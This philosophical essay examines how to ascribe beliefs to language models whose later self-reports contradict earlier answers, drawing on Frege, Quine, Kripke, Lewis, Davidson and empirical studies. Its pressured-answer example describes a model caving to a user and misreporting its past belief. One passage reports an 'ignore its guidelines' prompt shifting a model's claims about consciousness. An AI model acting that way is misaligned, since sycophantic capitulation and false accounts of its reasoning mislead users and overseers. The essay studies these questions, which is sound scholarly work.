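# Attributing beliefs to language models when their self-reports conflict with what they said before

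## The problem and four test cases

Belief ascription means saying that a subject believes something, as in "the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain". People routinely ascribe beliefs to one another, and now also to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This becomes difficult when a model's account of its own beliefs conflicts with what it said earlier. Suppose a user asks a model whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the model says yes, which is a popular myth. A few messages later, the user asks whether the model really believed that. The model answers that it never did and that it was repeating a common story. What, if anything, did the model believe when it gave its first answer?

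The transcript is consistent with three possibilities. The model may have believed the myth about the Wall and be wrong about its own past. It may have disbelieved the myth and asserted it anyway, in which case the later message is a kind of admission. Or it may have had no belief about the Wall because it has no beliefs at all. "I never believed it" would then be true, but only in the trivial sense that it would be true of every other sentence in the conversation.

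### Beliefs and reports of belief

In philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be true. The word implies neither doubt nor reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that an adult believes a vast number of things, only a few of which can be at the front of her mind at any moment. Each thing she believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, or stances that a subject can take towards a proposition, and one person may doubt a proposition that another hopes or fears is true. A belief ascription therefore names a subject, an attitude and a proposition, and philosophers dispute all three for language models.

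Some people object to using the word "belief" for language models. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post by Jessica on a statistics blog, a speaker retreats from "beliefs" to "subjective distributions", then to "belief-like representation" and finally to "states", while the audience objects at every step. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner (2026), finds that some philosophers think such talk is a category error and others take it as literally true. Anyone who prefers "belief-like state" still has to say which one the model was in when it gave its earlier answer.

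A self-report is a statement that a system makes about its own states. An avowal is a self-report of a present belief ("I believe that p"), and a retrospective report is about a past one ("I believed that p then"). Philosophers say that avowals have first-person authority, meaning that listeners presume a sincere speaker is right about what she believes. This presumption can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who accepts her therapist's mistaken opinion that she distrusts her mother, and so sincerely misreports her own attitude.

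The same privilege may not cover retrospective reports. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, observed that someone can find out whether she believes there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one, without looking inward. This method works for avowals but works badly for past beliefs, because considering the question now gives her current opinion, which is misleading exactly when she has changed her mind. A model misapplies Evans's method if it judges the Great Wall claim false and on that basis reports that it never believed the claim.

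### Three kinds of conflict

In the simplest conflict, the model asserts p and later asserts not-p. For example, it says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and later says that it isn't. Both statements are about the Wall, and at most one is true. They don't establish what the model believed at either time, because someone who changed her mind could make the same two statements.

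In another kind of conflict, the model asserts p and then says "I do not believe that p". Both statements could be true, because p can be true without the model believing it. But it is absurd to assert them together, as in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out the usual explanation in *Assertion and Belief*. A speaker who asserts p presents herself as believing p at that moment, and the second half of the sentence takes this back. The absurdity disappears if the speaker isn't asserting p. For example, a pupil can read "The side gate is closed" off a worksheet and add that she doesn't believe it without saying anything strange.

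Zheng and colleagues also asked 12 language models whether the speaker of such sentences made sense. Most models' answers depended on whether the speaker was asserting the sentence or reading it aloud. With the models' reasoning mode on, the reading-aloud setting raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary coherent sentence. The models' reasoning traces suggest that they recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it, rather than working out what a speaker would have to believe. So a model's correct judgments about Moorean sentences do not show that its own assertions reflect any belief.

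The Great Wall exchange belongs to a third kind, in which the model asserts p and later reports "I did not believe that p then". The two conflict because the assertion represented the speaker as believing p at the time. The later report involves no Moorean absurdity, since "It rained yesterday, and I did not then believe it" is an ordinary remark. If the report is true, the first statement was either insincere or not a real assertion. If the report is false, the model is either wrong about its past or misrepresenting it now. This conflict tends to come with a plain reversal, since a model that denies having believed an old claim usually rejects the claim as well.

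The philosopher Saul Kripke's disquotation principle ties belief to a particular time. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, an agent who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes, at that time, what the sentence expresses. Under a converse principle, an agent who denies the sentence in the same manner, or withholds acceptance, does not believe it at that time. In the Great Wall exchange, the first answer would therefore be evidence that the model believed the myth then, and the later rejection would be evidence that it did not believe the myth later. Neither principle makes the later denial evidence about the earlier moment, so that inference needs a further argument.

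### How a chat model produces an answer and a later report

A language model is a neural network, and its weights, the numerical settings that training leaves behind, determine how it turns input text into output. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of them it computes the probability of each possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

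Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. The pick usually involves chance, a step known as sampling, so the same model can answer the same question differently a minute later.

The context window is the text that the network can process at once. In a chat, it holds the conversation so far, markers that show who wrote each turn, and often instructions from the operator that the user never sees. The weights ordinarily stay the same throughout the conversation, so the model at the tenth message differs from the model at the first only in the text it is processing.

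Millière and Buckner describe how developers build such a system in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model that is good at continuing any kind of writing but poor at following instructions. Post-training then uses sample conversations and human rankings of answers to make it respond like a helpful assistant. Post-training also shapes how the assistant talks about itself, including how readily it says "I believe".

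When the user asks "Did you really believe that?", the model runs a new computation over the transcript, including its old answer, and generates a continuation. Serving software commonly stores lists of numbers that the network computed for each earlier token, and the new computation uses them, so part of the internal state behind the first answer is still available when the model reports on it. But in the usual design these numbers depend only on the weights and the text up to that point, so a system that has discarded them can rebuild them from the transcript, apart from rounding differences. The network also computes the same numbers for a sentence whether it generated the sentence or somebody typed it in. A typed sentence might still be detectable because it fits poorly with what the network was predicting just before it. Experiments are needed to determine whether models actually use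 such traces when they report on their past, or compose a plausible story from the words alone.

### Four cases

**The pressured answer.** A user asks for the capital of Australia and the model says Canberra. The user insists that it is Sydney, and repeats this irritably after the model explains. The model apologises, agrees on Sydney, and when pressed says that it never really believed the answer was Canberra. A human witness who gives way like this may have come to doubt her memory, or may only want the questioning to end. A real change of belief is a serious possibility for a model, because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. But if the model did change its belief during the conversation, it believed the answer was Canberra at first, and its later claim that it never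 did is false.

**The two names.** Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, believes that Superman is strong and denies that Clark Kent is. Similarly, a model might read company files in which the same employee appears as Ruth Okafor and, after her marriage, as Ruth Mensah. The model affirms that Mensah approved a payment and denies that Okafor did. After the model learns that they are the same person, the user asks whether it had believed all along that Okafor approved the payment. The answer is no if the ascription has to respect the terms in which the model had the information (a de dicto reading), and yes if it only has to pick out the person the belief was about (a de re reading). The conflict involves no insincerity and would persist even if the model remembered the exchange perfectly.

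**The inserted answer.** Someone other than the model wrote the earlier reply. Developers can do this deliberately by placing text in the model's turn, which they call prefilling. Something similar can happen when a service hands a conversation from one model to another. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prefilled false claims into models' turns and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model that replies "I never believed that" may be correct, since it never accepted the claim. But it might be correct only by luck. If it disowns the claim merely because the claim looks false, it would have disowned the same sentence even if it had written it. A model's report about what it believed earlier can therefore be true without being based on anything that happened earlier.

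**Role-play.** The model answers as a character. Sturgeon and colleagues had models speak as historical figures, including Charles Darwin in 1882, a character suited to believing that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A model might affirm the aether in Darwin's voice, then drop the role and say that it never believed in it. This seems the easiest of the four cases if the model is like an actor, who does not assert her lines. But an actor has a life apart from her roles, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a language model does not, since the same token-predicting process produces both the role and the supposedly plain answer. The assistant that says "I was only playing Darwin" may itself be a character that post-training made the default.

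### Why the answer matters

Judgements of honesty depend on what the speaker believes. A speaker lies when she asserts something she disbelieves and means to be taken at her word. If she believes the falsehood she asserts, she has made a mistake. Smolin and Wilder note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who define and measure deception already presuppose beliefs. A developer whose model was sincerely mistaken about the Great Wall has some bad information to correct, but the problem is worse if the model knew better and told the user otherwise. Taking the model's later report at face value has an odd result, because every error it disowns with "I never believed it" would become an admission that it had said something it did not believe.

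Researchers also interview models about their own states, and the answers depend on how the question is worded. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that a model trained to follow instructions denied being conscious in 23 of 25 trials when asked only "Are you conscious?". When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said that it was conscious in 19 of 25. The second instruction may have gotten past a trained evasion to what the model believed all along. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that interventions of this kind instead make a model believe it is sentient when it did not before. It also notes that a model can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still lack accurate knowledge of itself. An interviewer cannot distinguish these possibilities from the answers alone, because each would produce the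 same change.

There are several competing views about what determines whether the model believed p. The view most deferential to the model holds that a sincere later report establishes what it believed before. A second view appeals to public commitments: by asserting p, the model took on an obligation to defend p or withdraw it, and that obligation determines what it believed for the purposes of the conversation. Interpretivists hold that the model believed p if the best interpretation of all its behaviour, including the later denial, includes that belief. Others look inside the network for a state that functions as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that such a state must meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The remaining views deny that a single believer persists from the first answer to the later report.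 Some of them posit several believers, such as the individual conversation or the character, and others posit none.

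## Describing a belief in the believer's words or in ours

On the de re reading, which lets us describe the belief in our own terms, the model believed all along that Ruth Okafor approved the payment, but on the de dicto reading, which keeps to the model's terms, it did not. Philosophers worked out this ambiguity for human believers. Some conflicts between a model's earlier and later statements disappear once the person attributing the belief says which reading she means.

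### The substitution test

If two names refer to the same thing, swapping one for the other normally leaves a true sentence true. "Hesperus" is an old name for Venus as it appears in the evening, and "Phosphorus" for Venus as it appears in the morning. Since "Hesperus is a planet" is true, so is "Phosphorus is a planet." In contexts that philosophers call extensional, such a swap never changes whether the sentence is true, because its truth depends only on which things it is about.

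A true belief report can often become false when one name in it is swapped for another name of the same thing. *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998) gives the example of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, who could have believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening without believing that Phosphorus did, although both names refer to Venus. A context in which such a swap can turn a truth into a falsehood is called intensional.

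The problem goes back to an 1892 paper by the German logician Gottlob Frege. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* credits the American philosopher W. V. Quine with bringing it into modern discussion. Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses. Frege held that inside a belief report, a name stands for its usual sense instead of its usual reference. On this account, the two names stand for different things in the report about Hammurabi, so they need not be interchangeable there.

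A belief report is de dicto if replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether the report is true, and de re if it can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, philosophers have used these labels for three different contrasts: the grammar of the report, which substitutions preserve its truth, and whether it attributes a property directly to the object. The second is the one that matters for an employee with two names.

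### Quine's two forms of belief

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Quine (1956) describes a man called Ralph who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and suspects he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. The two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know this and will sincerely say that Ortcutt is no spy. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

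Quine's answer is that belief reports come in two logical forms:

Believes(Ralph, *that the man in the brown hat is a spy*)

Believes(Ralph, Ortcutt, *being a spy*)

The top line relates a believer to a proposition. We can't swap one description of a person for another inside the proposition, so it doesn't follow that Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy. The line below it relates a believer, an object and a property. Ortcutt is the object, so the report stays true whatever the ascriber calls him. Only this form supports the claim that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, which is more specific than the claim that Ralph believes there are spies. A de re report like this lets the ascriber choose the words for the object, but not freely reword what the believer thinks about it.

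In this second form, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepts both reports but denies that they mean Ralph contradicts himself. Ralph would contradict himself only if he held a single belief, of Ortcutt, that he both is and isn't a spy, and Ralph has never combined the two beliefs.

### When a belief is about a particular person

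Quine thought that a report of the two-place form generally implies one of the three-place form, a step that philosophers call exportation. David Kaplan gave a counterexample in 1969. Suppose Ralph reasons that there are finitely many spies and that no two are exactly the same height, and concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. If exportation were always valid, there would be a particular person whom Ralph believed to be a spy, even though he had no evidence about anyone.

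Kaplan therefore restricted the step. Ralph's term for a person must denote that person, be *of* him (he had a part in how Ralph came to use it), and be vivid (it has a substantial role in Ralph's picture of the world). "The man in the brown hat" plausibly meets these conditions, but "the shortest spy" does not. Philosophers called latitudinarians reject the restriction and let every term that denotes something export. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this erases a real difference between two believers. Sally infers on general grounds that there is exactly one person at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy, while Brenda has watched this person, Bill, enjoying himself. Both believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but only Brenda seems to have a belief about Bill. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, argues that exportation only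 seems to defeat Quine's account because Quine's readers conflate two distinctions that he kept apart.

The restriction matters when someone audits a model. If Ruth approved a payment, a model with no information about her or any other employee will still agree that whoever approved the payment approved it. With unrestricted exportation, the auditor could then report that the model believed of Ruth that she approved the payment, and ask why it hadn't told anyone.

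### The two names, worked through

This case assumes that the model has beliefs. Ruth's actions are the source of the records under both names, and the model uses both names while working through the files, so both names plausibly meet Kaplan's condition. Before it learns that Okafor is Mensah, the model affirms "Mensah approved the payment" and denies "Okafor approved the payment". The table pairs statements that an ascriber might make about the model at that stage.

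| Pair of ascriptions | Reading | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| It believed that Mensah approved the payment. It did not believe that Okafor approved it. | Both de dicto | No. Both are true. |
| It believed that Okafor did not approve the payment. It believed of Okafor that she approved it. | De dicto, then de re | No. Both are true. |
| It believed of Okafor that she approved the payment. It believed of Okafor that she did not approve it. | Both de re | No. Both are true, although one of the beliefs must be mistaken. |
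| It believed of Okafor that she approved the payment. It did not believe of Okafor that she approved it. | Both de re | Yes. The denial is false. |
| It believed that Okafor approved the payment. It did not believe that Okafor approved it. | Both de dicto | Yes. The affirmation is false. |

Two statements about a belief contradict each other only when one affirms and the other denies the same ascription on the same reading. Believing that someone did not approve a payment also differs from not believing that she did, as Quine points out about Ralph and the man at the beach. Ordinary English blurs this difference, because "the model doesn't believe she approved it" usually conveys that the model thinks she didn't.

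Now the model learns that there is only one Ruth, and the user asks what it believed before. If she suspects that the model lied when it denied that Okafor approved the payment, she needs the de dicto reading, because a liar must disbelieve her statement as she words it. If she wants to know whether the model had evidence about this employee that it could have used, she needs the de re reading, and the answer is yes. From then on, if the model accepts that Okafor is Mensah, it cannot consistently affirm the approval under one name and deny it under the other, since ignorance no longer excuses the conflict.

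Many ordinary belief reports mix the believer's perspective with the reporter's. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, propose that "*a* believes that *p*" is true when a reporter who temporarily accepted *a*'s beliefs could infer *p* from them, optionally adding premises of her own. Their example is a pupil, Mary, who writes on a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. Her teacher can truly say that Mary believes that 2+2 = 7, which follows from what she wrote. He can also truly say that Mary believes that 2+2 = 5, which follows from her first line and his own knowledge that 1+4 = 5. Mary would reject that second description. Someone who reports a model's belief may likewise be adding a premise that the model never had, and the model's later "I never believed that" may be a correct objection to that premise. Robert Brandom also explains the two readings by whose commitments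 the reporter draws on, and his account fits the view that public commitments settle what the model believed.

### Where labelling stops helping

The case of Ruth is easy to describe because the ascriber has two names to match the model's two. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke 1979) describes a believer for whom this fails. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from the people around him, and accepts "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres is London, and he still accepts everything he accepted in French.

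*Kripke's puzzle about belief*, a teaching handout, sets out how the contradiction arises. Pierre sincerely accepts his French sentence, so the disquotation principle, applied in French, gives us "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie". A translation principle says that a true sentence stays true when translated into another language, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. But Pierre declines to accept the English sentence "London is pretty", so by the converse disquotation principle he does not believe that London is pretty. Both conclusions are de dicto, so the de re/de dicto distinction doesn't separate them. Nor can we avoid the contradiction by denying that Pierre means London by "London". In a passage quoted in *Puzzling Pierre*, Kripke points out that Pierre uses the name just as his neighbours do, and nobody doubts that they mean London.

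Kripke offers no solution and says his main thesis is that the puzzle is a puzzle. One popular response, according to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, is that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis thought that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" are both true. But according to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, he argued that Pierre believes neither the proposition expressed by "London is pretty" nor the one expressed by "London is not pretty". If Lewis is right, the words after "believes that" are a less direct guide to what someone believes than they appear to be.

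Most models answer in many languages, so they can easily end up in Pierre's position. If a model affirms a claim about a city when asked in French and denies it when asked in English, someone reporting both answers in English has to use the same sentence for the claim each time.

In another of Kripke's examples, the believer has only one name. Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish statesman, and doesn't realize they are the same man. He can both affirm and deny "Paderewski had musical talent" without being irrational. When a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and later that it isn't, a defender could similarly suppose that it thinks of Canberra in two ways, and has affirmed the claim under one and denied it under the other. But this defense needs evidence that the model has split one city into two, because otherwise it could excuse any inconsistency.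 Peter gives such evidence when he says that he means the other Paderewski and attributes different careers to the two men.

The distinction between the believer's words and ours doesn't resolve the conflict in the pressured answer about Canberra or in the Great Wall case, because the model affirms and denies the same sentence under the same description. We need evidence about the model to find out what it believed, and describing the belief more carefully can't provide that.

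### Beliefs about oneself

A retrospective report such as "I believed that Okafor approved it" is also about the speaker, and beliefs about oneself raise a separate difficulty. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, borrows a case from John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory, is wandering in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library. However much he reads, he may not know that *he* is Lingens, or that *this* is aisle five on floor six.

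Lewis strengthens the point with two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they know all the true propositions, what they lack can't be another proposition.

Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, so to believe a proposition is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in one of those worlds. Other properties one can ascribe to oneself, such as being the god on the tallest mountain, belong to some inhabitants of a world but not others, so they correspond to no proposition. Lewis calls self-ascription belief de se, and treats ordinary de dicto belief as a special case of it.

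A model can be in something like Lingens's situation. Suppose it reads a log in which an assistant tells a customer the wrong price, and it concludes that the assistant made a mistake, without recognizing that the log is of its own earlier conversation. Its belief is not de se, though it is about itself de re if the assistant in the log and the model reading it are the same thing. If asked whether it has ever given a wrong price, the model may sincerely say no. Conversely, if someone inserts an answer the model didn't write, the model may accept "I said that" about it. Whether a model's "I" refers to the model at all is a separate question.

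### Does a model have descriptions of its own?

A de dicto ascription is supposed to respect the believer's own terms, which is possible only if the believer has some. The fact that a language model learned all its words from human writing is no reason to doubt that it does, since people also learn their words from others.

We ask too much of a believer if we require it to know the words we use to describe its belief. Quine points out that we can describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's fearing true a certain English sentence, though the mouse knows no English. He compares this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. With a model we risk the opposite mistake, because its English is fluent and we may assume that its sentences mean what they would mean if we said them. Tancredi and Sharvit describe Hal, who thinks that "prime" applies to any number one less than a cube, and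 so says that 26 is prime. In one sense Hal believes that 26 is prime, but in another he doesn't, because he isn't thinking about primes. We would need to draw the same distinction for a model that had learned a slightly wrong use of a technical term.

Evidence from inside the network is easy to misread here. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that current models represent a word differently depending on its context, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play". "Mensah" and "Okafor" will therefore have different internal representations, but so will two occurrences of "Mensah" in different sentences. Different numbers alone don't show that the model has two ways of thinking of one woman. The model could also have two ways of thinking of her without attaching a different description to each name. Kripke notes that many people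 could describe Cicero and Tully only as a famous Roman orator, and still wonder whether they were the same man.

A better sign is how the model uses what it has read. Suppose it learns that Mensah was on leave in March, and it uses this to answer questions about Mensah but not questions about Okafor until someone tells it that they are the same person. It is then keeping separate information under the two names, as Lois Lane does under "Superman" and "Clark Kent", and a de dicto report would reflect that separation.

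A de re report requires none of this, but it depends on facts outside the model. Slater (1999), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, quotes Lewis's view that beliefs are in the head but that de re beliefs generally are not. Two copies of a model could read identical files in which "Ruth Mensah" refers to different women at different companies. Their internal states would match exactly, but their beliefs would be about different people. Nobody could tell from a copy's activations alone which woman its belief was about.

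The reversal curse is the best-known finding that seems to show models storing facts under one description and not another. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on invented facts that linked a name to a description in one order. When asked in the opposite order, the models almost never gave the right answer, and they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. In a test on real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son. These figures are for 2023 models and don't indicate how often a 2026 model fails in this way.

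On one interpretation, such a model believes something about Pfeiffer under the description "Tom Cruise's mother" but lacks the belief under her name. The objection is that this is a failure of retrieval. Someone who can recite the alphabet forwards but stumbles when reciting it backwards doesn't have two views about the order of the letters. When asked whether Clark Kent is strong, Lois is given his name and says no, whereas the model in the celebrity test fails to come up with a name. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, which suggests that the difficulty is in retrieving what was stored in training.

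The objection seems right about the celebrity result, but a better test would be to give the model both names and ask whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother. If it agrees, it had the information and the earlier question failed to bring it out. If it denies this but still answers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, it is affirming and denying the same relation between the same two people, and a difference in how it represents them becomes a serious explanation. The two-names case doesn't depend on this result, because there the model reads both names in the files and affirms one sentence while denying the other.

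### How models report other people's beliefs

Other researchers have tested whether models understand belief reports about others, and the early results were poor. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained small models on an artificial logical language. When every expression kept its meaning in all contexts, they could use a probe of one model's internal representations to predict whether two sentences had the same truth value with 98.8% accuracy. When they made meanings depend on context, accuracy fell to 79.9%. English belief reports also depend on context in this way, and Wu and colleagues found little sign that the largest GPT-2 and BERT models, from 2018 and 2019, represented this dependence.

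In *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, Kamath and Bradford (2023) tested RoBERTa with sentence pairs such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met [pronoun]." If the dentist exists only in Mary's beliefs, the pronoun has to refer to Mary. RoBERTa favoured Mary more after verbs like "believes" than after verbs like "sees", and more with "a dentist" than with "that dentist". But "that dentist" refers to a real person whatever the verb is, so the verb should have mattered less there, and it didn't. RoBERTa had learned each clue separately but not how they combine.

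The largest recent test is KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. The questions use true statements and false versions of them. In a typical question, the user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it, as in "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes even when p is false, because the question is about the user's belief. The full study, covering 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

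Nature Asia's summary of *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) divides the models into older and newer groups, using the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 as the dividing point. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging her belief. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

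When the belief belonged to a third person ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. This makes it hard to conclude that the newer models can't tell a belief from a fact. A likelier explanation is that developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and the models do this even when asked only about what the user believes. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

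KaBLE's results bear only indirectly on what models themselves believe. A believer can lack the skill of reporting beliefs. A small child may believe that there is a biscuit in the tin well before she can work out what someone with false information about the tin believes. A program with no beliefs could also score perfectly on KaBLE by answering yes whenever the question repeats the stated belief. The results do suggest checking whether the habit of assessing p when the question is about belief also leads models to misapply Evans's method when they report their own past beliefs. KaBLE has no questions about models' own earlier answers, so testing this requires experiments that compare a model's report with independent evidence of its earlier state.

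## The view that the model's own word settles it

A model's own account is the most obvious evidence of what it believed. The view that defers most to the model holds that its sincere report settles what it believes or believed, and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. On this view, if the model sincerely says it never believed the myth about the Great Wall, it never did.

There is a good case for this view, since people already treat one another this way. When a friend says she thinks the shop is shut, nobody asks for evidence that she thinks so. A de dicto ascription also has to respect the terms in which the believer holds the information, and the believer is well placed to report them. A model that has read Ruth's files can say "I took Okafor and Mensah for two people", and an ascriber who ignores this may describe her own picture of Ruth instead of the model's. The American philosopher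 Daniel Dennett went further, predicting in 1994 that a robot capable of robust conversation would "rival its own monitors" as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling (quoted in Perez and Long, 2023, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*).

None of this explains why a speaker should be right about her own beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know their own minds in a special way, but they largely disagree about what makes it special.

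### Why listeners defer to speakers

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took up the question in a 1984 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001). He thought the usual explanations failed. If people know their beliefs by looking inward, we still have to ask why they see their own beliefs more clearly than other people's. It doesn't help to point out that they need no evidence, because claims made without evidence are not usually more reliable.

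His own explanation starts with a man who says "Wagner died happy". Suppose the man and his listener both know that he holds this sentence true and that he knows what he means by it. Then he knows that he believes Wagner died happy, but his listener may not, since she may have misunderstood his words.

Davidson still has to show why we should presume that a speaker knows what his own words mean. A listener works this out from clues such as the speaker's actions, background and other remarks. The speaker can't interpret himself this way. The best he can do is say that his utterance of "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Davidson imagines two people with no common language who have to learn to communicate. If one of them uses sounds consistently enough for the other to interpret, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean, because there is no wider community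 whose usage he could be getting wrong. He can make particular mistakes, but it makes no sense to wonder whether he is generally wrong about his own meaning.

Much of this applies to a chat model, whose words users interpret successfully all the time. But the argument assumes that the speaker holds the sentence true, and with a model this is in dispute. If a model holds "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true, the argument explains how the model can tell us which belief it has, but it doesn't show that producing the sentence amounts to holding it true.

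Davidson also denied that fluent speech is enough for meaning. In another essay, he imagines that lightning destroys him and by coincidence turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman, who greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson says that Swampman means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word in a setting that would give it a meaning. A model's use of "house" derives from the writing of people who lived in houses, so it is not a coincidence, but that indirect history may or may not be enough to give the word a meaning.

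Evans's observation, that people answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p, supplies a method. Alex Byrne turned it into a rule, which Gertler (2011) examines in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

*Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that Evans did little to explain how facts about armies and treaties could tell someone about her own mind. The rule helps explain it. Someone who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining has thereby judged that it is raining. If she adds "I believe that it is raining", she is right about her belief even if the water she saw came from a hose.

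This argument suits models best. A model can answer a huge range of questions about whether p, and if it answers "Do you believe that p?" by the same route, its avowals will match those answers. Training may interfere by giving it a stock reply, such as "As an AI, I don't have beliefs", that it uses whatever p is. The method yields true avowals only if a model that concludes that p thereby judges that p, so the dispute about whether models hold anything true applies here too.

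Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), treats an avowal as the result of making up one's mind. On his view, a rational person who is asked whether she believes that p decides about p rather than searching herself for a belief, and her avowal expresses her commitment to p's truth. Lucy O'Brien describes this as the difference between asking "what do I believe?" and "what to believe?" Someone who discovers her own prejudice by watching how she treats people is asking only what she believes. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran calls this a spectator's point of view on oneself. O'Brien finds it unclear how the power to decide what to believe gives a person knowledge of what she believes.

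Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, argues that current models don't make up their minds, which would require a model to treat its earlier claims as its own, notice when evidence conflicts with them, and withdraw them because they were mistaken. Models often accept a correction when their answer was right and the challenge had no support. When a model replies "You are right, I was mistaken", Rousse regards this as a suitable conversational reply, not the withdrawal of a commitment. The argument is strong against a model that gives way to any challenge but weaker against one that gives way only to good evidence, and Rousse doesn't measure how often models do either.

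### Present avowals and retrospective reports

These arguments support "I believe that p" much better than "I believed that p then". Davidson says that a speaker's claims about her beliefs at other times lack the authority of her present-tense claims. If she understands a sentence and holds it true at noon, she knows something about her beliefs at noon, but she may have rejected the same sentence at eleven. The difference is sharper on Moran's account, because a person can make up her mind about what to believe now but can't decide what she believed yesterday.

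Gertler argues that Evans's method can fail to show what someone believed even just before she was asked. Suppose someone with no opinion about the weather is asked whether she believes that it is raining. She looks outside, sees rain and truthfully says yes, but she formed that belief only after hearing the question. Gertler compares this to the rule "If you're wiggling your toes, believe that your toes are now wiggling." A person who follows it by trying to wiggle her toes will form a true belief, but she won't learn whether they were wiggling before she tried.

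One way to repair Evans's method is to use only the evidence one already had. Someone who has never thought about whether there are bicycles on the Moon can work out that there are none from what she knows about astronauts and gravity, and her answer probably reflects what she implicitly believed before. Gertler objects that this is no longer Evans's method, because it requires her to exclude new evidence. The restricted method is still useful for models, whose weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. If nothing in the conversation since the first answer bears on the Great Wall, a model that reconsiders the question draws on the same stored information as before, so its current verdict is fair evidence of its earlier one.

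In the disputed cases, though, the user has usually objected or supplied a correction before the model gives its report, and even "Did you really believe that?" hints that the answer was wrong. An investigator could delete everything after the original question and ask it again several times. The answers would be better evidence than the model's report, but using them doesn't rely on the model having any authority about itself.

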